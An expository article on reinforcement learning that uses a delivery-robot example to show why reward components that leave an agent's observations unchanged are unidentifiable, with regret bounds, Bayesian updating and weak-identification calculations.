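# Which parts of a reinforcement-learning objective an agent can learn from experience, and why unidentifiable reward components cannot be recovered

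## What does an agent experience, and where is its objective in that?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to act from the consequences of its actions. The agent may be a program playing an arcade game, a controller steering a robot, or a system choosing treatments for patients. It repeatedly acts and observes what happens. A number called the reward expresses how well the agent is doing, and its task is to collect as much reward as it can over time.

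Most introductions assume that the agent finds out what reward it has earned. According to *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026), this assumption suits tasks such as board games, where the reward is easy to observe, correct, and determined by a state the agent can see. Many tasks don't meet these conditions. A software agent can easily assess a patch it has just written, but only a resource-intensive end-to-end test confirms whether the patch works. An inspection robot has to decide whether to open a door, but can't tell from the door's appearance whether the room beyond is dangerous.

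An agent in that position is uncertain about how the world responds to its actions and how much those responses are worth. It can clearly learn something about the responses from experience, but it can learn about their worth only if the unknown part of the objective affects what it observes. Stating this precisely requires some definitions, most of them standard.

### Actions, observations and the process law

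At each step $t$ the agent takes an action $a_t$ and then receives an observation $o_t$. The sequence of all actions and observations up to now is the history,

$$h_t = a_1 o_1 a_2 o_2 \dots a_t o_t .$$

Apart from what it knew at the start, the agent has only its history to learn from. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that takes the history $h$ and gives the next action, or a probability $\pi(a \mid h)$ for each possible action $a$. "Keep doing what worked last time" is a policy. Any learning algorithm, however elaborate, is also a policy because it chooses each action based on everything it has seen so far, so a result that holds for every policy holds for every learning algorithm.

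Observations usually come from an underlying state $s_t$, the facts about the environment at time $t$ that affect what happens next. In a Markov decision process, the standard model in the field, the probabilities $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ of the next state depend only on the current state and action. If the agent gets only partial or noisy information about the state, the model becomes a *partially observable* Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) notes that one can always treat the entire history as the state, which restores the Markov property but may make the set of states impractically large.

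The agent does not know everything about its situation, and a single symbol can hold all that it does not know. The parameter $\theta$ is a pair,

$$\theta = (\mu, r),$$

with the dynamics $\mu$ in one half and the reward function $r$ in the other. The dynamics cover how states change and what observations they produce, and so they fix the probability $\mu(o \mid h, a)$ of each possible next observation. The reward function assigns a true reward $r_t = r(s_t, a_t)$ to what the agent does in a given state, whether or not anyone reports that number to the agent.

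However complicated the machinery inside the environment may be, all that reaches the agent is a stream of draws from the probabilities in $\mu$. Lu, Van Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit*, build their whole framework on this observation. Multiplying the probabilities along a history gives the chance of that history as a whole:

$$P_\theta^{\pi}(h_t) = \prod_{i=1}^{t} \pi(a_i \mid h_{i-1})\, \mu(o_i \mid h_{i-1}, a_i).$$

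This is the process law, the probability distribution over whole histories that policy $\pi$ produces under parameter $\theta$. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) write it in the same form in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*. Milz, Shapiro and Zhou (2026) also attach a law of the whole process to each parameter in *Stochastic Optimal Control with Side Information and Bayesian Learning*. Their law needs no superscript for the policy because the decision maker's actions don't affect how the data, such as customer demand or asset prices, arrive. In reinforcement learning, the policy does affect the data, because an agent sees what an action leads to only if it tries that action.

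The product has one factor for each action and one for each observation, but none for the reward. The reward function can influence the process law only through an observation that depends on it.

### Value, regret and belief

Rewards that come later usually count for less. With a discount factor $\gamma$, where $0 \le \gamma < 1$, the discounted return is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{t-1} r_t .$$

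Gazi and colleagues explain the discount as a chance of stopping: after each step the process goes on with probability $\gamma$ and otherwise ends. It then lasts $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps on average, which is 100 steps for $\gamma = 0.99$. The value of a policy is the return it earns on average over chance,

$$V_\theta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\theta^{\pi}\Big( \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{t-1} r_t \Big),$$

and the subscript is there because the same behaviour can be worth a lot under one parameter and little under another.

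Regret compares the agent with one that knew the parameter from the start:

$$\mathrm{Reg}_\theta(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} V_\theta(\pi') - V_\theta(\pi).$$

*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) leaves out the discount, as many authors do, and adds up the shortfall over a fixed number of rounds. It also defines a Bayesian regret, which averages the regret over the possible parameters, weighted by how probable the agent considers each one. Both versions measure the shortfall in true reward, so an agent can have large regret and no sign of it.

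The weights in that average come from the agent's prior $w(\theta)$, its probabilities for the parameter before it has seen anything. After a history $h_t$, Bayes' rule turns the prior into the posterior,

$$w(\theta \mid h_t) = \frac{w(\theta)\, P_\theta^{\pi}(h_t)}{\sum_{\theta'} w(\theta')\, P_{\theta'}^{\pi}(h_t)} .$$

The factors $\pi(a_i \mid h_{i-1})$ appear in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so they cancel. The agent learns nothing about the world from the bare fact that it chose a certain action, only from what it observed afterwards. (When the parameter varies continuously, as in the work of Milz and colleagues, an integral replaces the sum.)

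Putting the reward function inside $\theta$ assumes that the objective is a fact about the world, which the agent may discover but cannot alter. Armstrong and colleagues study agents that learn their reward function while already acting on it. Their running example is a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. If the parents agree, asking either of them tells the child something that was already true. If the mother would answer "banker" and the father "doctor", the child chooses the career by choosing whom to ask, and it is a stretch to call this learning. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *uninfluenceable* when the reward function depends only on the environment and lies outside the agent's control, a condition built into the pair $(\mu, r)$.

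### Where the reward can sit

In the most familiar setup, the agent receives its reward as a signal. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), each thing the agent perceives consists of an observation and a reward, so its history contains every reward it has earned. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a "received scalar signal (reward)", assumes the same setup. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) examines what goals must be like for the hypothesis to hold. An agent with a reward signal can start out knowing nothing about $r$ and learn about it from experience, because the reward is part of what it perceives. A different reward function would put different numbers into its history as soon as the agent tried something on which the two functions disagree.

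Alternatively, the agent may receive no separate reward signal but know how to compute the reward from what it observes. Lu and colleagues define reward this way, as a given function of the history, the latest action and the latest observation. In their example, an arcade-game agent's reward is the change in the on-screen score. They contrast this with the textbook of Sutton and Andrew Barto, where the environment supplies a designated reward signal, though they add that such a signal can form part of the observation. Only the dynamics are then unknown. The same is true of the inventory problem of Milz and colleagues, in which the manager knows the price of each unit ordered, the penalty for unmet demand and the charge for leftover stock, but not how demand varies. Sales data reveal the demand, and because the manager already knows the costs, learning about demand also means learning what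 each order is worth.

For part of their analysis, Foster and Rakhlin explicitly assume that rewards are known and deterministic and that only the transition probabilities are unknown. They remark that this does not meaningfully change the difficulty of the problem. That is right in their setting, because their learner would otherwise observe the rewards, but the remark does not apply to a learner that never observes them.

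Some objectives depend in part on something the agent cannot observe directly. In *Sublinear Regret for Learning POMDPs* (2021), the reward is a function of a hidden state and the action, so an agent that does not know the state does not know what reward it has just received, though it does get noisy observations of the state. An agent can have even less information than that. The essay *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* opens with the example of Alice, who lives in Dominica and gives money to the Against Malaria Foundation to save somebody in Africa. She cares about the result but will probably never see it. The essay then gives a small formal example with two hypotheses about the reward. The agent observes the same things under both but should do opposite things. Wang's theory also contains pairs of worlds in which the reports are identical but the outcomes are reversed.

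An unobserved reward is a different problem from a hidden state, and an agent can face either one without the other. In *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (2022), the agent never observes the underlying state, but it does observe the reward, which is a function of the observation. It can therefore know its reward even when it is very uncertain about the state. The essay on imperceptible rewards gives the opposite case, a robot that must sort gold and silver balls by weight. The robot sees every ball and bin but does not know which metal is heavier, so it cannot tell good sorting from bad until it runs an experiment.

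An agent has a *partially known objective* when it knows part of its true reward, or can infer that part from its observations, but another part, the hidden reward component, appears in no observation. The hidden component still counts toward the true reward. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) studies rewards that the agent sees only some of the time, and gives the example of a household robot that spills water while its owner is out. Nobody scolds the robot, but the floor is still wet, so the missing feedback does not mean the reward is zero.

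### The delivery robot

For example, a delivery robot might choose between route A and route B in each round. Deliveries succeed with probability 0.8 on A and 0.6 on B, and each success is worth 1. The robot sees whether each delivery succeeds, but it doesn't know either rate at the start. Its choice of route doesn't affect the chances of success in later rounds, so the problem has only one state. Foster and Rakhlin would class it as a bandit problem, the simplest kind in the field. Lu and colleagues use a similar example, in which an agent picks one of several biased coins and observes heads or tails.

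Suppose the robot follows the policy "start on A, stay on a route after a success, switch after a failure". One possible sequence for its first three rounds is (A, success), (A, failure), (B, success). The policy gives each of these actions probability 1, so only the observation probabilities affect the result, and the process law gives the sequence probability $0.8 \times 0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.096$.

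The robot can easily learn the rates. Suppose it initially assigns equal probability to route A having a success rate of 0.8 or 0.6, and then sees eight successes in ten runs. That record has probability $0.8^8 \times 0.2^2 \approx 0.0067$ at the higher rate and $0.6^8 \times 0.4^2 \approx 0.0027$ at the lower, so the posterior probability of the higher rate is about 0.71. After 80 successes in 100 runs, the odds in favour of the higher rate are more than 9,000 to 1.

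Route A may also disturb nesting birds. If it does, each use of the route lowers the true reward by 0.5, whether or not the delivery succeeds. The robot has no sensor that detects this, and nobody tells it afterwards. The label $\theta = 1$ means the route disturbs the birds, and $\theta = 0$ means it does not. The dynamics half of the parameter, which consists of the two success rates, is the same in both cases; only the reward half differs. A successful run on A yields a true reward of 1 if $\theta = 0$ and 0.5 if $\theta = 1$; a failed run yields 0 or −0.5, respectively.

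The robot has no warden to report its reward and no camera over the nests. If a warden radioed it the net reward after every run, it would have a reward signal. If a camera reported each disturbance and the robot knew the penalty for one, it could compute the reward itself. Route A's effect on the birds would then be part of the dynamics, and the robot could learn it the same way it learns the success rates.

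Averaged over the luck of single deliveries, the true reward of one run is as follows.

| | Success rate | True value if θ = 0 (no disturbance) | True value if θ = 1 (disturbance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 |
| Route B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Better route | | A | B |

With a discount factor of 0.99, always taking A has a value of 80 if the birds are undisturbed and 30 if they are disturbed, while always taking B has a value of 60 in either case. Over 100 rounds without discounting, if the birds are undisturbed, the regret is 0 for always taking A and 20 for always taking B. If they are disturbed, it is 30 for A and 0 for B.

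The robot can learn each route's success rate by driving both often enough, and it will find that A delivers more parcels. To know which route is better, it must also know whether $\theta$ is 0 or 1. Can it learn that from driving too?

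## Why can no learner recover a reward component that leaves its experience unchanged?

The robot cannot learn $\theta$ because nothing it observes depends on $\theta$. Each route ends in success or failure with the same probabilities whether or not route A disturbs the birds. A short proof shows that no algorithm can recover $\theta$ from this experience, however long it runs.

### Parameters that look the same

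Two parameters $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are *observationally equivalent* if they give the same process law under every policy:

$$P_\theta^{\pi}(h_t) = P_{\theta'}^{\pi}(h_t) \quad \text{for every policy } \pi \text{ and every history } h_t .$$

A part of the parameter is *identifiable* if it has the same value in any two observationally equivalent parameters. The whole parameter is identifiable if no two different parameters are observationally equivalent. Equivalently, the map from parameters to distributions is injective (one-to-one), which is how *A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020) states the condition.

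Both ideas come from econometrics, where the standard example is separating supply from demand using only data on prices and quantities. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018) traces the problem to Philip Wright, who noticed in 1915 that what looked like an upward-sloping demand curve for pig iron was really a supply curve, revealed as demand shifted. Lewbel's informal test is whether we would know the parameter if we had unlimited data, and so knew exactly which distribution the data come from. If we would not, no algorithm or amount of data can recover it.

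In the textbook definition of Dufour and Hsiao (2006), two candidates are observationally equivalent if they give the data the same distribution. That definition includes no policy because the economist does not influence the data. For a learning agent, the distributions have to match under every policy the agent could try.

*On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (Yu, 2026) gives an example of two environments that produce identical demonstrations but are not observationally equivalent. A learner watches a demonstrator who has two actions, 0 and 1, and always takes action 0, which gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 would give a reward of 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so trying it once would tell them apart. The reward for action 1 is therefore identifiable, even though these demonstrations do not reveal it.

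Recorded data can fail to show what caused an outcome even when they contain every action. In another of Yu's constructions, the demonstrator privately flips a coin and picks the action that matches it, and the outcome always matches too. The record doesn't include the coin, so it can't show whether the action or the coin produced the outcome. An agent that picks its own actions at random can find out, because if the action has no effect, the outcome will match its action only half the time.

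With finitely many actions, two parameters give the same process law under every policy if they do so under the policy that chooses uniformly at random after every history. If the laws match under this policy, dividing out the action probabilities shows that the parameters agree on $\mu(o \mid h, a)$ for every history that can occur. The process law under any policy is the product of these factors and the policy's action probabilities, so the two parameters also give the same law under every other policy.

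The robot's two success rates are identifiable, since a different rate would change the probability of success on the first run. The cases $\theta = 0$ and $\theta = 1$ differ only in the reward function, which no observation depends on, so they are observationally equivalent.

### The proof

The robot can follow any policy for $T$ rounds before guessing whether $\theta$ is 0 or 1. Under the policy in the earlier example, the sequence (A, success), (A, failure), (B, success) has probability 0.096 whether or not the route disturbs the birds. Every other history also has the same probability in both cases, because every factor in the product is the same.

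The guess, which we can write $\hat\theta$, depends only on the history and perhaps on some random numbers the robot draws for itself. The probability that it guesses 1 is therefore

$$\Pr{}_{\theta}(\hat\theta = 1) = \sum_{h_T} P_\theta^{\pi}(h_T)\, \Pr(\hat\theta = 1 \mid h_T).$$

Neither factor in the sum changes with $\theta$, so this probability is some number $q$ in both cases. The robot is therefore wrong with probability $q$ if the birds are undisturbed and $1 - q$ if they are disturbed. These probabilities add up to 1, so at least one is 1/2 or more. In the worst case, no algorithm can do better than ignoring the deliveries and tossing a coin.

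This result holds for any number of rounds $T$. An estimator is *consistent* if it converges to the true parameter value as the amount of data grows without limit, and Lewbel notes that we cannot hope to find a consistent estimator for a parameter that is not identified.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer in terms of belief. The posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the two process laws:

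$$\frac{w(\theta{=}1 \mid h_t)}{w(\theta{=}0 \mid h_t)} = \frac{w(\theta{=}1)}{w(\theta{=}0)} \cdot \frac{P_1^{\pi}(h_t)}{P_0^{\pi}(h_t)} = \frac{w(\theta{=}1)}{w(\theta{=}0)} .$$

The ratio is 1 for every history that can occur, so a robot that starts out 30% confident that the route disturbs the birds will still be 30% confident after a million deliveries.

This assumes that the success rates are known. If they are not, the posterior for the rates will still narrow. Milz and colleagues prove, for their setting, that the posterior concentrates on the set of parameters that best fit the data, and on a single parameter if the set has only one member. The robot's set has two members, which have the same pair of success rates but different values of $\theta$.

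### The cost in lost reward

A wrong guess matters only if it leads to worse deliveries, so consider how the robot actually divides its time. Let $x$ be the share of rounds in which it uses route A, averaged over chance. This share is an average under the process law, so it is the same for $\theta = 0$ and $\theta = 1$. If the birds are undisturbed, each round on B loses 0.2. If they are disturbed, each round on A loses 0.3. The regret per round is therefore

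$$0.2\,(1 - x) \ \text{ if } \theta = 0, \qquad 0.3\,x \ \text{ if } \theta = 1 .$$

Using A more often lowers one of these and raises the other. They meet at $x = 0.4$, where both equal 0.12, and at any other share one of them is larger than that. Another way to see it is to take a weighted average with weights 0.6 and 0.4:

$$0.6 \times 0.2\,(1 - x) + 0.4 \times 0.3\,x = 0.12 .$$

The $x$ cancels, so the weighted average is always 0.12 and the larger of the two regrets can never be below that. The weights can also be read as prior probabilities. A robot that gives disturbance a probability of 0.4 values a run on A at $0.8 - 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.6$, the same as B, so every policy has the same Bayesian regret under that prior.

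The worst-case loss is at least 12 over 100 rounds and at least 120,000 over a million rounds. Because this regret grows in proportion to time, the robot never gets closer to the performance of an agent that knew $\theta$.

The calculation works for any pair of equivalent parameters with opposite best actions. If the wrong action loses $a$ per round under one parameter and $b$ under the other, the worst-case regret per round is at least $ab/(a+b)$. In the demonstrator example, both losses are 1/2, and Yu proves the bound of 1/4 for any learner that only sees the demonstrations. A learner that copies the demonstrator has a worst-case regret of 1/2. One trial of the untried action can reduce the regret to zero in that example, but the robot has already tried both of its actions many times, so another trial would not help it.

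More data cannot lower the bound, because the argument holds for any number of rounds. More computation cannot lower it either, since the proof places no limit on how the robot turns its history into actions. Yu makes a similar point about larger models, which can't make up for experiments that nobody ran. Randomisation does help a little. Always using B risks a regret of 0.2 per round, and mixing in A for 40% of rounds brings the worst case down to 0.12. But the bound already allows for mixing, so nothing more is available from that direction. Nor does the trouble come from mistakes that the robot can't undo, since every round starts afresh. (The two-hypothesis example in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* has no irreversible mistakes either.)

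*On the Complexity of Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Foster, Foster and colleagues, 2023) supports the same conclusion with a more general theory. It studies a learner that earns a reward in each round without observing it and must recommend a decision at the end. The paper bounds the loss of that decision from above and below using the decision-estimation coefficient. This is roughly the loss that the best available decision could still suffer under some model whose observation probabilities lie within a distance $\varepsilon$ of a reference model. As the number of rounds grows, $\varepsilon$ shrinks, and in a learnable problem the coefficient shrinks with it. For a delivery robot that already knows both success rates, the models $\theta = 0$ and $\theta = 1$ are at distance zero, so both stay within the allowed distance however small $\varepsilon$ becomes, and the coefficient stays at 0.12.

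### Beliefs that move because of the prior

An apparent exception is a Bayesian robot, which can update its beliefs about the birds if its prior connects them to something it observes.

Suppose the robot is again unsure whether route A's success rate is 0.8 or 0.6, and considers both equally likely. Its designer reasons that a rate of 0.8 would mean open meadow, where the probability of disturbance is 0.7, while a rate of 0.6 would mean woodland, where it is 0.2. So the robot starts with a probability of 0.45 for disturbance. After eight successes in ten runs, its probability for the higher rate is about 0.71, and its probability for disturbance has risen to about 0.56. After 80 successes in 100 runs, its probability for disturbance is very close to 0.70.

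It will stay there. Once the robot knows the success rate, no further deliveries can move its belief about the birds. *The Bayesian Way* makes this the definition of a nonidentifiable parameter, following the statistician Philip Dawid. In *The Bayesian Way* (2025), $\theta_2$ is nonidentifiable if it is independent of the data $y$ once $\theta_1$ is given:

$$p(\theta_2 \mid \theta_1, y) = p(\theta_2 \mid \theta_1).$$

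Here $\theta_1$ is the success rate and $\theta_2$ is the effect on the birds. The equation follows from Bayes' rule, because the probability of the data depends only on $\theta_1$ and so cancels. The data can change the probability the robot assigns to each success rate, but the probability of disturbance given a success rate stays as the designer specified it.

*Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (Florens and Simoni, 2021) describes how such a prior can make the data look informative. If we average over the success rates, using the prior's weights for each case, we get one probability for the delivery record if the birds are disturbed and another if they are not. A record of eight successes in ten runs is about 1.5 times as probable with disturbance as without it. This ratio comes entirely from the assumed link between birds and terrain, even though it looks like ordinary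 evidence about birds.

A second designer might believe the reverse, that birds nest in woodland and avoid open meadow, and swap the 0.7 and the 0.2. This designer's robot arrives at a probability of 0.20 from the same 100 deliveries. It values a run on A at 0.7 and keeps using A, while the first designer's robot values the same run at 0.45 and switches to B. Both robots have updated correctly, and no delivery record will show which designer was right.

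A vague prior doesn't avoid the problem. If the hidden reward component could be any number, one might spread the prior weight evenly over the whole number line. Those weights don't add up to 1, so the prior is called improper. Data often turn an improper prior into a proper posterior when the parameter is identifiable. *The Bayesian Way* reports a theorem that the joint posterior is proper only if the prior for the unidentified part, given the identified part, was already proper, so data can't fix an improper prior for the unidentified part.

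### Differences that do not matter

The robot loses reward because the best route differs between the two parameters. Many unidentifiable differences cause no such loss, so it helps to ask separately whether experience determines the parameter, the value of the best policy, and the best policy itself. Small changes to the delivery problem can change the answers.

| What the robot cannot observe | Parameter identifiable? | Best value per round identifiable? | Best route identifiable? |
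|---|---|---|---|
| Whether A has a hidden cost of 0.5 | No | No, 0.8 or 0.6 | No, A or B |
| Whether A has a hidden cost of 0.1 | No | No, 0.8 or 0.7 | Yes, A |
| Which of two routes, each with success rate 0.6, has a hidden cost of 0.5 | No | Yes, 0.6 | No |
| Whether a third route, with success rate 0.3, has a hidden cost of 0.5 | No | Yes, 0.8 | Yes, A |

A hidden penalty on A changes the best route only if it exceeds 0.2, A's advantage in deliveries. If the penalty is smaller, the robot can be permanently wrong about its reward function and still take the best route. In general, a group of equivalent parameters causes no regret if a single policy is optimal under all of them. If no such policy exists, some regret is unavoidable, and its size depends on how much the parameters differ.

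In problems with several states, there is a large family of harmless changes known as potential shaping. Pick any bounded function $\Phi$ of the state and replace the reward $r_t$ with

$$r_t + \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t).$$

For example, a robot might receive a bonus on reaching its charging station and lose a corresponding amount on leaving. When we add up the discounted rewards, each $\Phi(s_{t+1})$ cancels against the next step's $-\Phi(s_{t+1})$, leaving only $-\Phi(s_1)$. The starting state does not depend on the policy, so every policy's value shifts by the same amount. The best policy therefore stays the same, and an agent does not need to learn $\Phi$ to act optimally.

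The same family limits what an observer can infer from an expert's actions. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that even unlimited data on an expert's behaviour determine the reward only up to a potential of this kind. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly proves that, for an expert whose objective also favours varied actions, the only reward changes that leave the distribution of its trajectories unchanged are potential shaping and changes to situations it never encounters. Such an expert shifts its action probabilities in response to small differences in reward, so a hidden penalty of 0.1 on route A would show in its behaviour, but not in that of an expert that simply takes the better route.

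### Parameters that are almost equivalent

A learner cannot distinguish two reward functions that produce exactly the same experience, and it learns only slowly to distinguish two that produce nearly the same experience. Econometricians call a parameter weakly identified when the data determine it in principle but carry little information about it.

Suppose someone installs a cheap microphone on route A. On each run it registers an alarm call with probability 0.50 if the birds are undisturbed and 0.51 if they are disturbed, and the robot knows these figures. The two process laws now differ, so $\theta$ is identifiable. To measure how much one run reveals, take the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities of what the microphone registered, and average it over the possible results. If the birds are in fact undisturbed, this gives

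$$0.5 \ln\frac{0.50}{0.51} + 0.5 \ln\frac{0.50}{0.49} \approx 0.0002 .$$

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. It is also the average amount by which one run raises the log-odds in favour of the truth. Going from even odds to odds of 20 to 1 requires about 3 nats, or roughly 15,000 runs.

The robot can't speed this up by choosing its routes cleverly. Foster and Rakhlin show that the divergence between the distributions of the learner's history under two parameters is the sum of the expected divergences of the observations in each round. The learner's choices add nothing to this sum, because given the same history it chooses the same way under both parameters. Each run on A therefore adds 0.0002 nats, and each run on B adds none.

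A lower bound on the probability of error follows from the two-point method, which the statistician Lucien Le Cam developed. The total variation distance, $\mathrm{TV}$, between two process laws is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. "The robot guesses 1" is such an event. If its probability is $q$ when $\theta = 0$, it is at most $q + \mathrm{TV}$ when $\theta = 1$. The two error probabilities therefore add up to at least $1 - \mathrm{TV}$, and the larger is at least half of that. Pinsker's inequality says that $\mathrm{TV}$ is at most the square root of half the divergence, so after $n$ runs on A

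$$\text{larger error probability} \;\ge\; \tfrac12\,(1 - \mathrm{TV}) \;\ge\; \tfrac12\left(1 - \sqrt{\tfrac{0.0002\,n}{2}}\right) = \tfrac12\left(1 - 0.01\sqrt{n}\right).$$

When $\mathrm{TV} = 0$, this reduces to the impossibility result. In the microphone example, the larger of the two error probabilities is at least 0.45 after 100 runs and at least 0.25 after 2,500. No method can bring both down to 0.05 in fewer than 8,100 runs. The obvious method, counting the calls and checking whether their share exceeds 0.505, takes about 27,000 runs.

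The regret bound extends in the same way. The share of rounds on A may now depend on $\theta$, but the two shares can differ by at most $\mathrm{TV}$, so the weighted average gives a worst-case regret per round of at least $0.12\,(1 - \mathrm{TV})$. Over $T$ rounds the robot loses at least $0.12\,T\,(1 - 0.01\sqrt{T})$ in one of the two cases. This bound peaks at about 178, near round 4,400. Total regret never decreases, so the worst-case loss is at least that large over any longer period. Without the microphone, the loss would pass 178 by round 1,500 and grow without limit.

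These bounds are valid, but they can be far too low in problems with many actions. *Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam with Interaction* (2024) points out that the classical techniques, including Le Cam's, do not give tight bounds for learners that collect their own data. Foster and Rakhlin's analysis of a bandit problem with $K$ actions shows why. The learner must neglect at least one action, and the hardest alternative is a world in which that action is the best. Choosing the alternative after seeing which action the learner neglects gives a lower bound on regret of order $\sqrt{KT}$, whereas fixing a pair of worlds in advance gives a bound that does not grow with $K$.

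### What would make the hidden part learnable

The impossibility proof assumes that the robot's observations have the same probabilities whether $\theta = 0$ or $\theta = 1$, and that both values are possible. The robot can learn which route is better only if one of these assumptions no longer holds.

The probabilities would change if the learner had a new source of observations, such as the warden's radio, the camera over the nests, the microphone, or an answer from somebody who has looked. The source doesn't have to be accurate, but its reports must depend on $\theta$, so a more precise record of deliveries would not help.

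An added assumption can exclude one of the cases or tie it to something observable. If the robot's designers are certain that the planners kept every route away from nesting sites, they can rule out $\theta = 1$ before the first delivery. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* makes a general assumption of this kind by letting the reward depend only on differences that some experiment could reveal. Economists facing the supply-and-demand problem often assume that a factor, such as the weather, affects supply but has no direct effect on demand. Lewbel says that identification always requires a model, even in a pure experiment.

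A new source of observations usually helps only with an added assumption. The microphone is useful because the robot knows how often the birds call when disturbed and when undisturbed. If it didn't know those rates, calls on 51% of runs could come from disturbed birds, or from undisturbed birds that are slightly noisier than expected. Those two possibilities would be observationally equivalent, so the microphone wouldn't help.

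## If an unknown parameter does affect experience, will learning reach the optimal value?

With the microphone on route A, the robot's observations depend on whether the route disturbs the birds, so the hidden penalty is identifiable. An agent can often learn an identifiable parameter and then approach the optimal value, but only if it keeps taking the actions that reveal the parameter, and it can have good reasons to stop.

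### When learning succeeds

Learning is easiest when informative data arrive whatever the agent does. Milz and colleagues analyse this case using an inventory manager who sees customer demand in each period and wants to learn how it varies with an observable context, such as the season. The manager's candidate distributions include the true one, and no other candidate predicts the same demand in every season. The posterior concentrates on the candidates that fit best, so it concentrates on the true distribution. The main technical conditions are that the set of candidates is closed and bounded, that the prior density is positive everywhere on it, and that the context keeps returning to each of its values.

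The proof compares how well the candidates predict. As data accumulate, each candidate's average log-probability per observation settles at a fixed level. A wrong candidate's level is lower than the truth's by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, so the odds against it grow exponentially. In the robot's case, if route A's success rate is really 0.8, each run adds on average about 0.09 nats of evidence against a rate of 0.6, which multiplies the odds in favour of the truth by about 1.1.

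A good posterior then gives a good estimate of the optimal value. Suppose an agent adds the expected immediate reward to the discounted optimal value of the next state, and its remaining uncertainty makes this sum wrong by at most $e$. Milz and colleagues use the standard result that the optimal value the agent computes is then wrong by at most $e/(1-\gamma)$, because the same error can recur at every later step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this is 100 times $e$. If the robot's estimate of A's success rate is off by 0.01, its estimate of the value of always taking A is off by 1, compared with a true value of 80 when the birds are undisturbed. As the posterior concentrates, $e$ goes to zero, so the computed value converges to the true optimal value.

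The manager's orders do not affect the demand data in this model, so Milz and colleagues do not study a decision maker who considers what they will learn from an action. But a shop's orders can affect its data. A shop that sells out records its sales but not the demand it failed to meet, so a larger order would have revealed more of that demand.

When actions do affect the data, evidence comes only from the parts of the environment that the agent visits. Ortega and Braun (2010), in *Convergence of the Bayesian Control Rule*, describe two hypotheses that make the same predictions in one region and different predictions in another. A policy that stays in the first region gathers no evidence to distinguish them, and a policy that enters the second only briefly may leave before it has gathered enough. This problem remains even when the agent's hypotheses include the true one. Meulemans, Nasser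 and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, call that condition a "grain of truth" and point out that Bayesian predictions then converge to the true probabilities, even in a world that keeps changing. But an agent can come to predict its own experience accurately and still be wrong about actions it never takes.

Posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling, is a simple way to keep exploring. Before each episode, the agent draws one complete model at random from its posterior. It acts for the whole episode as if that model were true, and then updates. Goo and Hong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, prove a regret bound for finite Markov decision processes with $S$ states, $m$ actions and $K$ episodes of $H$ steps each. The rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent observes them. Leaving out logarithmic factors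 and a term that hardly grows with $K$, the Bayesian regret is at most of order

$$\sqrt{S\,m\,H^3 K}.$$

No algorithm can improve on this rate for every prior. The average loss per episode falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$, so quadrupling the number of episodes halves it.

Goo and Hong's bound holds for any prior and does not require the posterior to concentrate on the truth. Given the history, the drawn model and the true model have the same probability distribution, so their optimal values are equal on average. The expected regret is therefore the expected difference between what the chosen policy would earn in the drawn model and what it earns in reality. The agent then follows that policy and observes the rewards and transitions that cause the difference. It can therefore learn from any difference large enough to add much regret, and it does not need to learn facts that affect neither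 rewards nor transitions.

This argument fails if the agent doesn't observe its rewards. Suppose the robot has no microphone and assigns a probability of 0.4 to the birds being disturbed. However many deliveries it has made, posterior sampling still draws $\theta = 1$ in 40% of rounds, and the robot takes route B in those rounds. It loses an average of 0.08 per round if the birds are undisturbed and 0.18 if they are disturbed. Its expected loss under the prior is 0.12 per round, the same as for every other policy.

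### Mistakes the agent cannot undo

Goo and Hong's agent starts fresh in every episode. Without these resets, a single bad action can do permanent damage. Suppose the robot learns of a third route, C, which crosses an old bridge. If the bridge is sound, deliveries on C succeed with probability 0.95. If it is rotten, the first crossing wrecks the robot and ends its deliveries. If we ignore the birds, route A is worth 0.8 per round.

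An identifiable parameter can cause as much loss as an unidentifiable one if finding it out may be fatal. The state of the bridge is identifiable, since one crossing reveals it. But if the bridge is sound, the agent loses 0.15 in every round before its first crossing, and if the bridge is rotten, it loses 0.8 in every round from the crossing onwards. Weighting the two losses as in the calculation for the hidden cost gives $0.15 \times 0.8 / 0.95 \approx 0.126$, so every policy loses at least 0.126 per round in one of the two cases, over any number of rounds.

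For this reason, no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret (regret that grows more slowly than time) in general environments. Theorists often use a weaker standard, *asymptotic optimality*. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, define it by comparing values from the current history onwards:

$$V_\theta^*(h_t) - V_\theta^\pi(h_t) \to 0 .$$

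Here $V_\theta^*(h_t)$ is the best value still attainable after $h_t$, and $V_\theta^\pi(h_t)$ is what the agent's policy will earn from there. Both are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Regret compares the agent with one that acted well from the start, whereas this definition compares it only with the best it could still do from its present position.

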